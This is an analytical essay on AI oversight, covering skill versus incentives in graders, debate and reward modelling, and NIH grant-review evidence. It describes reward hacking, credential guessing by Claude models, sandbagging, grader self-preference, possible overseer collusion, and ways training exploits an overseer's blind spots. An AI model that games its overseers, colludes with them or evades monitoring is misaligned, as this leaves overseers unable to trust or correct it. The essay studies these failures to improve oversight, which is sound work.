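# Choosing overseers for AI systems: skill versus incentives

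## What overseers do and what is asked of them

AI oversight means judging what AI systems produce and do, so that people can correct those systems, restrict them or decide whether to release them. An overseer can be a person, a panel, an organisation or another AI model. People who appoint an overseer want one that can tell good work from bad and has no reason to misreport what it finds, but candidates who are strong in one of these respects are often weak in the other.

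A developer that has just trained a new model might need its behaviour graded before release. The developer's strongest existing model could do this and would understand most of what the new model does, but the same team built it, on similar data. An older model or reviewers from outside the company would be more independent but would understand less of the new model's behaviour.

Anthropic faced this choice before it released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's pre-release tests, describes an audit of about 4,100 sessions. In each session, an investigator model steered Mythos 5.1 through a simulated scenario, and a judge model scored its conduct on several dozen scales. Claude Mythos 5, the direct predecessor, was the judge, and it shared the investigator role with a variant of itself that lacks safeguards.

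So Anthropic chose skill, and it had some reason to. It had earlier used older, less capable models to check its computer-use training environments (simulated desktops on which a model practises tasks) for loopholes. Those models missed loopholes that newer ones could find, and Anthropic had not rechecked older environments after improving its process. A fuller audit flagged around half of the environments because they rewarded cheating or made it possible.

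A different risk is that a grader will favor models from its own family. Anthropic had its models grade transcripts of unacceptable conduct and varied only the stated author. Mythos 5.1 scored the same transcript about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when the prompt named Claude as the author. The effect is very small, and no model since Claude Opus 4.7, including Mythos 5, had clearly shown it on this test. It still matters because Mythos 5.1 is a natural candidate to judge later models.

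The overseen system is the AI system being judged, or its developer, and the principal is the party on whose behalf the overseer judges. In the audit, Mythos 5 oversaw Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic. The roles can change within a single project. Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to many of its internal message channels and asked whether a draft of the alignment findings misrepresented anything. In that review, Anthropic was the overseen party and the principal was in effect the reading public. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate, with reservations about what Anthropic had left out. Outsiders can't easily tell how much that verdict is worth, because Anthropic had trained the reviewer and written its instructions. Anthropic calls the exercise experimental.

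### Verdicts that train

Some verdicts inform decisions, such as whether to release a model, and others are used to train the model through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more. A video game supplies its own score, but most useful tasks have none, so developers build one from judgements. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which people give feedback on the system's behaviour, for instance by marking which of two attempts they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict that feedback and then scores far more attempts than people could read. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback when an AI model supplies the judgements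 instead of people.

Training strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because the overseer made a mistake. A system can therefore get a high score without doing well by exploiting errors in its overseer's judgements, which is called reward hacking. Leike and colleagues reproduce an example from Atari games, in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new player against it. The score from the reward model kept rising while the real game score collapsed. A system doesn't need to intend to cheat for this to happen. An overseer's blind spot does more harm in training than in a one-off review, because the system gets many attempts at finding it and earns reward each time it does.

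### Four ways of organising oversight

Much of the research on oversight assumes an overseer weaker than the system it judges. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup as a weaker but trusted judge evaluating a powerful but untrusted model. The schemes below compensate for the judge's weakness in different ways.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method, called debate, in which two AI systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. For example, if the question is where someone should go on holiday, one system might answer Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive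 in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this exchange without having thought about passports beforehand. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds as a question for experiment. The judge is the overseer, but a model trained to predict human verdicts can judge most debates to save human time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has sketched a safety argument based on debate. One of its conditions is that the judgements, human or simulated, reliably reward correct answers on the questions that actually come up.

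In recursive reward modelling, AI helpers assist the human judge. Leike and colleagues start with an agent, A₁, that people train with ordinary feedback on a task simple enough for them to assess. A₁ then helps them assess a more capable agent, A₂, during its training, and in general Aₖ₋₁ helps them train Aₖ. To train a system that writes fantasy novels, for example, a person might rely on helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each helper's task has to be simpler than the task it helps to judge. The overseer is the person and the helpers together, and the person's share of the work shrinks with every step. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes by early helpers grow into large ones later.

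In AI-assisted auditing, an AI model searches for faults. One version uses an investigator agent, a language model equipped with tools, which questions the overseen model over many turns and then reports what hidden behaviour that model probably has. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with planted behaviours for testing such agents. In another version, the AI model reads logs. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluator, investigated a hack of the model-hosting site Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). METR's small team delegated most of the reading to AI models and spent roughly $400,000 on them. The human team is formally the overseer in such a case, but the AI models also act as overseers because they select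 what the team sees.

On a human review panel, several people judge the same output, and someone combines their verdicts by vote, average or discussion. The members may be crowd workers comparing two answers or specialists testing a model for dangerous knowledge. The overseer is the whole panel, including the rule for combining verdicts, because the same opinions could approve a release under a majority vote and block it under a rule that gives each member a veto. Irving and colleagues suggest that a majority of randomly chosen judges may do better than one judge, and that people who judge well on independent tests could receive more weight. Adding members helps against individual slips but does little against a mistake that most of them make.

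### Skill and incentive alignment

Skill, or capability, is how accurately an overseer can tell good work from bad when it is trying to. It differs from the ability to do the work. Irving and colleagues point out that a novice at the board game Go can't assess a champion's move but can count the score at the end of the game. They also give a mathematical version. Let H be a judge that can carry out only quick checks. If a system offers an answer x to a question q and the judge checks it alone, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) holds", which make up the class NP. If an opponent may reply with any y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) holds". With enough rounds and perfect play, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, a class widely believed to be far larger. This is an analogy, since real debaters don't play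 perfectly and real judges aren't algorithms, but it shows how much the skill an overseer needs can depend on the oversight scheme.

Measuring an overseer's skill takes at least two numbers, its catch rate and its false-alarm rate, because an overseer that flags everything misses nothing. Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on logs that human reviewers had labelled. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, which means hiding one's real abilities. If 100 logs in 10,000 contained sandbagging, an auditor with those rates would catch 80 of them and raise 495 false alarms, so about six flags in seven would be wrong. That may be good enough for estimating how common sandbagging is, but it is much less suitable for finding every case.

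Incentive alignment is how closely the verdicts that benefit an overseer, or that it was trained to favor, match the correct ones. An auditor who would lose a client by writing a harsh report has poor incentive alignment. A conflict of interest is a stake in the verdict that could make the overseer less accurate, whether or not it does, so even an honest auditor can have one.

An AI model isn't paid, and its "interests" here are the behaviour that its training reinforced. Some of Anthropic's training environments showed a login screen without supplying a password, and rewarded attempts that guessed one. In later tests on environments without that flaw, every Claude model in use tried to guess credentials in every attempt. Anthropic interprets this as the rewarded habit spreading to new settings. One can predict such behaviour from the training without deciding whether a model wants to get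 in. Similarly, if a grader model was rewarded for agreeing with whoever rated it, that habit will probably affect its verdicts, and its incentive alignment depends on how often the verdict that agrees is also correct.

### How a verdict goes wrong

When an overseer passes work with a serious fault, the cause may be inability, bias, shared error or collusion. These causes have different remedies. More training, for example, helps against inability but could make collusion worse.

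Inability means that the overseer tried to find the fault and could not. A weak overseer often passes bad work more often than it fails good work, because it misses the faults that are hardest to see. This happened with the older models that checked Anthropic's training environments. To an outsider, this pattern looks a lot like leniency.

Bias is a systematic lean in verdicts that does not come from the quality of the work. One form is self-preference, an AI grader's tendency to rate its own outputs above others. A biased verdict changes when something irrelevant changes, so Anthropic could look for bias by changing only the author's name on a transcript. This test needs no ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the overseer. But it doesn't show which of the two scores was right, and it would miss a grader that favours a familiar style whatever the label.

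A shared error is a mistake that an overseer and the system it checks both make because they are alike, without either intending to hide anything. Suppose the system and its overseer would each get 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both err on only 1% of the questions, and the overseer catches nine in ten of the system's errors. If they make mistakes on the same questions, the overseer catches none. Their rate of agreement also rises from 82% to 100%, so anyone who takes agreement as a sign of quality will prefer the overseer that catches nothing. Researchers can measure, at least roughly, how alike two models are.

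Collusion occurs when an overseer and the system it oversees act together to hide faults from the principal. They may do so by agreement or because their dispositions match, and they need not communicate. A colluding overseer may look excellent from outside because it is strict and accurate on ordinary work, even though it stays silent about a few faults that matter. Collusion differs from shared error in that the overseer could have reported the fault. Anthropic describes its 0.1-point leniency as raising a "collusion risk". That wording is about right, because the leniency is a bias and would amount to collusion only if it worked to keep faults hidden.

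METR's investigation shows how hard it is to separate an overseer's skill from its incentives. As Hall and Thompson report, METR found that its main AI analyst, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. Perhaps the analyst could not tell that the agent's account was misleading. It may tend to side with whoever wrote the text it is reading, or it may have found the agent's excuses sound because the two had similar training. METR also warned that its methods were not robust to deliberate deception by its analysts. In any of these cases, the human team receives the same misleading summary.

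An investigator with ground truth can begin to tell why an overseer misses faults. Scattered misses suggest inability, misses that depend on who wrote the work suggest bias, and misses that coincide with the overseen system's own mistakes suggest shared error. If the overseer readily spots the same fault in an unrelated system's work, inability becomes a poor explanation and collusion a more plausible one. *AuditBench* gets its ground truth by planting faults, so it covers only faults that somebody thought to plant. The usual substitute is human labels, but these are also judgments and can be wrong. When Recchia and colleagues had people check GPT-4's answers by researching online, the participants became more confident in those answers, even where the answers were wrong.

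### Why skill and clean interests come apart

The surest way for an overseer to learn how an advanced model might hide a fault is to train such models first, and the places to do that are mostly companies that sell them. Someone with that background may hold shares in one of these companies, have friends there or hope to return. Reviewers without that background start with less expertise, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Huo (2026) describes in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* how Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. Even an independent team may need the developer's help. METR had to ask OpenAI several times for more capacity to run its AI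 analysts, and the limit rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

Skill and incentives are even more closely linked for AI graders, because the most capable ones come from the same few companies whose models most need grading. A developer that wants a first-rate grader can use its own model, which has much in common with the model being graded, or a competitor's, whose maker has its own commercial stake. Hall and Thompson therefore ask separately whether a model can audit well and whether it can faithfully audit another model from the same company. They also found that capable models don't always agree to do the work. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 both refused to label the logs, at least with the prompt they were given.

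This trade-off is not fixed. After the trouble with its training environments, Anthropic found that weaker models could catch more of the hacks that later, stronger models identify if they had much more computing time and better prompts and tools. The same resources can therefore make up for some of the skill that a more distant overseer lacks.

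## When skill outweighs bias

Suppose a principal can appoint one of two overseers. The first can detect 95% of faults but sometimes sides with the system it oversees. The second is honest but detects only 75%. If the first overseer passes faulty work with probability q regardless of what it finds, it catches 0.95 × (1 − q) of the faults, which is more than 75% when q is below about 21%. More generally, a biased overseer that can detect a share s of the faults catches more than an honest one that detects a share h when q is below 1 − h/s.

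How much bias a principal can accept therefore depends on the gap in skill. The skilled overseer would lose its lead at a q of about 5% if the honest one detected 90% of faults, but only at about 47% if the honest one detected half. A biased expert is easiest to justify where outsiders can detect very few faults, and the case weakens quickly as outsiders get better tools. The formula ignores false alarms and treats all faults as equally serious. An overseer that sides with the system mostly on grave faults does more harm than q suggests, so a careful principal would weight q by the harm the missed faults cause.

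### When the overseen system adapts

The break-even point is valid only if faults occur in the same places whoever the overseer is. This stops being true once the overseer's verdicts affect how the system behaves.

Suppose the skilled overseer always passes the same tenth of case types, perhaps those written in a style it favours, instead of siding with the system at random. If faults are spread evenly, it catches 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, of them and still beats the honest overseer. If all the faults move into the favoured tenth, it catches none. It loses its lead once 21% of the faults are in that tenth, only about twice the share expected by chance.

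Training can cause this shift quickly. Suppose, as a crude model, that each round of training removes the faults the overseer catches and leaves the rest. Out of 100 faults, all 10 in the favoured tenth survive, along with 4.5 (5%) of the other 90. About 69% of the surviving faults are now in the favoured tenth, so the overseer catches only 29% of the survivors. After another round it catches 2%. Under this rule, four overseers would catch the following shares of faults.

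| Overseer | Faults spread evenly | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, sides with the system on a random 10% of faults | 85.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Skilled, always passes one tenth of case types | 85.5% | 29% | 2% |
| Honest, misses a random 25% of faults | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Honest, blind to a quarter of case types | 75% | 0% | 0% |

Real training is slower and noisier than this, but it moves in the same direction. The Atari-playing agents that Leike and colleagues describe exploited errors in a frozen reward model, and debaters in training can exploit a judge's errors in the same way.

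The last row of the table shows that honesty is no protection. A system gets the same reward for exploiting an honest overseer's blind spots as for exploiting a biased overseer's favours. Concentrated misses are easier to exploit than scattered ones. A tired reviewer misses faults more or less at random, while a reviewer who can't read a programming language misses every fault in code written in it. Inability often produces concentrated misses, so an honest but weak overseer may hold up worse in training than its average catch rate suggests. Neither skill nor honesty is enough alone under this pressure. Two overseers are safer than one, as long as either can flag a fault and their weak spots don't overlap.

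### Expertise and bias in grant review

The numbers so far are invented. The most useful source of real ones is a study of how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) chooses which medical research to fund. Committees of working scientists score the applications. A reviewer who works in the applicant's own area can judge the proposal better, but may also want that area to get the money. The economist Danielle Li measured both effects in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017). A working draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), sets out the model and method at length.

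In the model, the committee receives an application's true quality if it funds the application, and a fixed value U from other uses of the money if it doesn't. U is higher than the average quality, so a committee without advice would reject everything. A reviewer sees a signal of the quality, which is more precise for work in the reviewer's own area. The reviewer also gains a private payoff B if the committee funds work in that area, whatever its quality. The reviewer therefore recommends any application in that area whose expected quality is above U − B. The committee knows about B but can't check the advice.

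In a made-up example, quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, U is 6, and the reviewer sees quality perfectly. An unbiased reviewer recommends everything above 6. A reviewer with a B of 2 recommends everything above 4, and these projects are worth 7 on average, so the committee still gains by following the advice. With a B of 4, the reviewer recommends everything above 2, and the average falls to exactly 6, so the bad projects cancel out the benefit of the good ones. Above this threshold, which Li calls B*, the committee does best to ignore the reviewer, and Li proves that no advice remains informative. The committee can't subtract the bias, because a "yes" for a project worth 3 looks the same as a "yes" for one worth 9. A principal who receives only pass-or-fail verdicts from an overseer has the same problem.

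Li tested the model on 93,558 applications for the NIH's main research grant, which committees had reviewed between 1992 and 2005. Separating expertise from bias depends on one idea. Bias raises the chances of strong and weak applications alike, while expertise raises the chances of strong ones and lowers those of weak ones. In simplified form, Li estimated

chance of funding = a + b₁ × closeness + b₂ × closeness × quality + b₃ × quality + controls.

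Here b₁ measures bias and b₂ measures expertise. If close reviewers only had better information, b₂ would be positive and b₁ would be zero.

This needs a measure of quality for rejected applications too. Applicants for these grants usually describe research that is nearly finished, and they often publish it even if the NIH turns them down. Li matched the titles of applications to articles that the same scientist published within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted later citations. Among applications with the same score, funded ones did no better on this measure than unfunded ones, which suggests that the funding didn't affect it.

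Closeness was harder to measure. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years, but better scientists get more citations from everyone. To separate closeness from quality, Li used the fact that some committee members are permanent, serving four-year terms, while others are temporary. The two groups have similar scientific records, but permanent members have more influence, partly because each initially assesses eight to ten applications, compared with one or two for a temporary member. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had citations from the same total number of reviewers but from different numbers of permanent members.

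Li found both effects. In the published version, each additional permanent reviewer close to the applicant raised an application's chance of scoring above the funding cut-off by about 0.5 percentage points. The draft had put the effect on funding at 0.7 points, from a base of 21.4%. The benefit went mostly to good applications. The strongest quarter gained between 1.7 and 1.9 points, depending on the period over which Li measured quality, and the weakest quarter had no measurable gain. That fits a bias that helps every applicant close to a reviewer, combined with better information that counts against the poor applications. The draft estimated that funding decisions were over 50% more responsive to quality when a permanent member was close to the applicant. It also estimated that the bias helped an applicant as much as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality.

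To find the net effect, Li re-ranked the applications as if no permanent reviewer had been close to any applicant. In the draft, about 2,500 applications changed status, and the funded research earned two to three percent fewer citations. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports the published estimate as a loss of around 3%. Li concluded in the draft that the benefits of expertise "tend to dominate" the costs of bias, but wrote in the published article only that they "weakly dominate", which fairly describes a 3% difference.

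Skill narrowly outweighed bias after the NIH had removed the worst conflicts of interest. Its rules already barred an applicant's co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on the application. Li tested the next step, excluding people who merely work on similar things, which would have done more harm than good. We can learn little from this result about reviewers with money at stake, whom studies of drug advisory committees cover better. Closeness to an applicant's work also does not always make reviewers more favourable. Gallo (2016) presented results in which reviewers with more expertise gave harsher evaluations, and described earlier findings as conflicting.

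Citations are also an imperfect measure of research quality. If a whole field overrates established researchers, their work gets extra citations, and a reviewer's bias towards them looks like good judgement. Li's comparison of similar applicants reduces this problem but can't rule out the effect of tastes that a whole field shares.

The NIH case differs most from AI oversight in how much those being judged can adapt to their judges. Most NIH applicants had only one or two suitable committees, so they could do little to seek out friendly reviewers, though they may still respond over a longer period. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li points out that researchers who expect bias against their field may put less effort into good research or a good application. Re-ranking past applications can't capture that lost effort. An AI system in training also responds much faster than a scientist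 planning a career.

### The ally principle and its exceptions

Theories of delegation often start from the rule that, all else equal, a principal should give more authority to agents who share the principal's preferences. Gersen and Vermeule (2012) call this the ally principle in *Delegating to Enemies*. They argue that principals sometimes do better with agents whose preferences differ from their own or are uncertain, which they call the enemy principle.

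The ally principle depends heavily on the condition "all else equal." Jo (2010) explains in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* that the standard models support the principle when agents are fully informed and differ only in their preferences. It can fail when agents differ in ability, as candidate overseers usually do.

Jo found another exception when the agent is an organisation. In Jo's model, a subordinate makes the first decision, and a boss can change it with some effort. Suppose the principal's ideal outcome is 0, the subordinate's is 3, and the boss will overrule only outcomes more than 2 away from the boss's own ideal. A boss who agrees with the principal will accept anything up to 2, so the subordinate chooses 2. A boss whose ideal is −2 will accept nothing above 0, so the subordinate chooses 0, the principal's ideal. A person who signs off on an AI analyst's reports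 is in a similar position to the boss, since correcting a report takes effort. If the reports are too lenient, a rather stern person may produce more accurate final verdicts than a neutral one.

An amateur can also beat an expert who has the same bias. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) studies a principal who limits the decisions an agent may take, where an amateur is an agent who can't tell certain situations apart. Suppose pieces of work deserve 0, 1, 2 or 3 points, all equally likely, and the overseer wants to award 1.2 points too many. The principal permits only two scores, 0.7 and 2.7. An expert who sees work worth 1 wants to give it 2.2, so it gets 2.7. An amateur who can only tell weak work (0 or 1) from strong work (2 or 3) wants to give weak work 1.7 on average. That is halfway between the permitted scores, and in the model the overseer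 then chooses the lower one, so work worth 1 gets 0.7 instead of 2.7.

The amateur's average squared error is 0.29. The expert's is 0.38, even with the best list of permitted scores for the expert (0.6, 1.8 and 2.6). Because the expert has finer knowledge, the expert has more opportunities to inflate a score, and the principal has to distort the list to prevent this. Anesi and Seidmann show that with at least four possible situations, some amateur beats the expert at every intermediate level of bias. The expert is at least as good when the bias is very small, and neither is worth consulting when it is very large. A less biased agent is always better in their model, so the ally principle still holds in this case, but the preference for skill does not.

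A third exception arises when the overseer has to make an effort to find the right answer. In *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022), a president appoints a minister to choose between two policies. The president and the minister both value the right policy at 1, but only the minister bears the effort of finding out which it is. Suppose that effort counts as a loss of 0.3, and the president is 80% sure of the answer. A minister who agrees with the president would gain only 0.2 by investigating, so they don't investigate and, by the president's own estimate, are right 80% of the time. An undecided minister would gain 0.5, so they investigate and are always right. In the fuller model, where the minister can choose what to learn and how much, the best choice is someone who leans the same way as the president but less strongly. A developer that is fairly sure its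 model is safe therefore has a reason to appoint a reviewer who is less sure.

Extra skill can make a biased overseer worse. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, models a principal who can act on a public prediction or hand the decision to someone with private information. Suppose a regulator assigns a loss of 4 to releasing a dangerous AI model and a loss of 1 to blocking a safe one, so it would block any model with more than a 20% chance of being dangerous. The overseer would block only above 50%. Public evidence puts the chance at 60%, so an overseer with no other information blocks the model, and the regulator's expected loss is 0.4. A better-informed overseer runs tests that move the estimate to 40% or 80% with equal probability. At 40%, this overseer releases the model, although the regulator would have blocked it. Averaged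 over both test results, the regulator's expected loss rises to 0.9.

In Xu's model, handing over the decision helps only if the private information can move the estimate to either side of the range in which the two disagree, which here means below 20% or above 50%. An overseer's knowledge has to be large compared with the disagreement, which is the same trade-off as in Li's model.

### Handing over one decision or all of them

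In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a person should let an AI system decide on their behalf. They compare agents by how accurate their beliefs are, how closely their values match the person's, and which options they have access to (their "reach"). The answer depends heavily on how many kinds of decision the person hands over.

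Universal delegation means preferring the agent's choice to one's own in every possible decision. Even if the agent has identical values, this requires what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust, meaning that if the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, the principal must come to expect at least t as well. If values can differ, the condition is stricter. Once the principal learns what the agent believes and wants, the agent must share every preference the principal then has between two options. If they still disagreed about one pair, delegating a decision between just those two options would be a mistake. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment.

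Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. In one example, the principal thinks rain is 50% likely and will have the chance to buy, at an unknown price, a bet that pays 1 if it rains. The agent thinks rain is either 60% or 40% likely, and the principal believes the agent is badly underconfident: when the agent says 60% it always rains, and when the agent says 40% it never does. The principal should let the agent decide at any price, even though the two would disagree about some bets. If the price is 0.9 and the agent says 60%, the principal would want to buy but the agent would refuse. The principal does no worse by delegating, because without the agent's forecast the principal wouldn't have bought at that price either.

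In another example, a box holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Alice knows nothing more, so she always opens it and earns 2 on average. Bob can first rule out one of the amounts that isn't in the box. If he shared Alice's values, his choices would earn her about 2.33. But Bob values every outcome either 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice does, and she can't tell which, so his choices earn her about 1.92. His information raises her average earnings by 0.33, but his misalignment lowers them by 0.42, so she does slightly better deciding for herself.

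A biased agent can still be the better choice if it has more options. Herrmann and colleagues give a case in which Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can also open two extra boxes, both with good contents. The average return rises from about 0.67 to 1.9, so Alice would gain even if Bob took a fee of 1. The nearest equivalent for overseers is access. A developer's own staff may be able to examine a model's training data when an outside reviewer can't, which could justify using them despite a conflict of interest. However, an agent with more options also has more ways to do harm.

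The difference between the two kinds of delegation also explains why training demands so much of overseers. A principal who delegates one kind of decision relies on some idea of which cases will come up, so disagreements on rare cases hardly matter. But a system that earns reward from the overseer's mistakes will make those rare cases common. The principal then needs an overseer that is right in nearly every possible case, which is close to the universal condition.

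### Which assumptions hold for AI overseers

In all these models, the overseer has stable beliefs and aims. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this rarely holds for neural networks, whose preferences may be inconsistent or change with context. They defend the assumption by arguing that delegation should only get harder with less stable agents. That argument supports the negative result about universal delegation better than the positive one about particular decisions. An overseer whose behaviour varies with context may perform well on the cases that justified its appointment but behave differently on later ones.

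Most of these models also assume that the principal knows how biased the overseer is. Herrmann and colleagues call that unrealistic for AI systems and treat the agent's values as uncertain. Still, an AI grader's bias is easier to measure than a person's. The NIH destroys individual reviewers' scores after each meeting, whereas a developer can run an AI grader on thousands of labelled cases and repeat them with the author's name changed. Such tests give a good estimate of the average q but are much worse at finding a narrow weakness. If a grader always passes a type of fault that makes up 1 in 1,000 faults, a test on 1,000 randomly chosen faults has a 37% chance of including none of that type. Training may involve far more than 1,000 attempts, which gives the AI being trained more chances to come across the weakness.

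An AI grader tends to treat similar inputs similarly, and copies of it share its habits. Its q is therefore better understood as concentrated in certain types of case that it passes than as a random chance of passing each case, which puts the grader in the rows of the table that collapse. If the same grader will supply training rewards, a principal who has measured q at 10% on a random sample shouldn't be reassured that this is below the 21% break-even point.

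The exception about effort applies mainly to people. A human reviewer who expects to find nothing may stop looking early, since looking further takes the reviewer's own effort. An AI grader uses the principal's computing time, so the principal can order more searching, though training may still have left the grader with a habit of stopping early. The amateur's advantage could carry over to AI graders, since a developer can restrict a grader to a few permitted scores or withhold details from it. But the developer would need to know the direction and rough size of the bias, and the bias would have to be about the same for all kinds of work. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI graders. The overseer's interests are also fixed in the models, although in practice payment or further training can change them.

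The choice depends most on the assumption that the mix of cases stays stable. This assumption is reasonable for a one-off review of a finished model, provided that the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test. In such a review, a skilled overseer with a modest, measured bias can be the better choice. The assumption fails for a grader whose scores feed directly into training. Repeated audits fall in between, because developers fix the faults an audit finds and leave the ones it misses. A developer that reruns the same audit after each round of fixes, and releases the model once the audit reports no faults, is selecting for faults that the auditor can't or won't report.

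## Choosing the judge of a debate

A grader whose scores feed into training has to be right in almost every case, and few candidates are both that skilled and free of conflicting interests. Debate is meant to separate the two requirements. The debaters supply most of the skill, so the principal can choose the judge mainly for its interests. The debaters' own interests matter less because the rules set them against each other.

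*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version of debate in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) at Google DeepMind. A solver answers a maths problem, a critic responds to the answer, and a judge votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The critic gains what the solver loses, so training rewards it for pointing out any fault that the judge will accept. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes the hope behind debate, which is that debaters will find and explain subtle flaws that a judge would miss through lack of expertise, care or time.

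In a debate, the critic looks for faults and the judge decides whether they are real or invented. Suppose a critic objects to every answer, right or wrong, so the judge can't learn anything from the fact that it objected. If the judge accepts 80% of the objections to wrong answers (its catch rate) and 30% of the objections to right ones (its false-alarm rate), the difference between the two rates, known as Youden's J, is 50 points. A judge that can't tell real objections from invented ones has a J of zero, however good the critic is. If the critic instead objects only when it believes an answer is wrong, the judge needs much less skill, because it can do well just by agreeing with the critic.

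Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models, but most of the early experiments used debaters that hadn't been trained to debate. The results were mixed, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, trace this partly to what the judge could see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges who couldn't read a passage the debaters could see. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found weak effects or none when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting the passage. When a principal oversees a stronger model, though, the judge can usually see the work but can't fully assess it.

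### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested that harder case on five pairs of models, each made up of a weaker judge and a stronger model that played both debaters. A proposer solves a problem, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and both make further speeches before the judge rules on the answer. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argues for its answer without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles about patterns in grids, all with answers that a program could check.

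The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60% of answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.375. The table shows how many points (hundredths of macro-F1) debate added compared with consultancy. Its last two columns cover a sample of the judge's correct verdicts and show how often the judge worked something out for itself instead of only summarising the arguments.

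| Judge | Debaters | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-122B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

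Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no measurable difference in the last two. The size of the gain depends somewhat on how the judge's prompt is worded. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.

In the three pairings that gained, the share of wrong answers the judge endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. Endorsing fewer wrong answers is more useful for training than rejecting fewer right ones, because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces it, while failing to reward a right one mostly just wastes an attempt. A one-sided defence made judges more likely to agree with the proposer whether or not the proposer was right. The critic gave judges something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail.

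The pairings that gained were those in which the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was without a critic, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Being better at solving the problems wasn't enough. On its own, gpt-oss-120B solved 68% of the programming tasks and its judge solved 59%, but as a critic it was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. In most cases, that judge also stopped checking for itself after reading a critic's claims.

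In the pairings that gained, judges who saw only the opening critique reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who saw the whole debate. A principal who is marking finished work can therefore probably skip the later speeches.

### A test to run before appointing a judge

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the gap between critic and judge on the intended kind of work before relying on debate. A principal could do this in four steps, the last of which goes beyond their proposal.

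1. Collect problems with known answers that resemble the ones the judge will face, and have the strong model answer them.
2. Have the judge and the critic separately mark these answers as right or wrong. If the critic isn't clearly better, it has little to offer this judge.
3. Have the judge mark the answers again with the critiques in view. It should endorse fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones.
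4. Show the judge critiques that are known to be false, and count how often it accepts them.

The last step matters because a judge can pass the first three by copying a good critic. In a follow-up post, *When Does Debate Help a Weak Judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge labelled 87.5% of cases correctly when the critic was right but only 46.6% when the critic was wrong. The problems a critic gets wrong are probably harder, which explains part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues still concluded that the judges were probably rubber-stamping the critic much of the time. The high rates of checking in the table don't rule this out, because they cover only correct verdicts and a judge can work through part of a problem before adopting the critic's conclusion.

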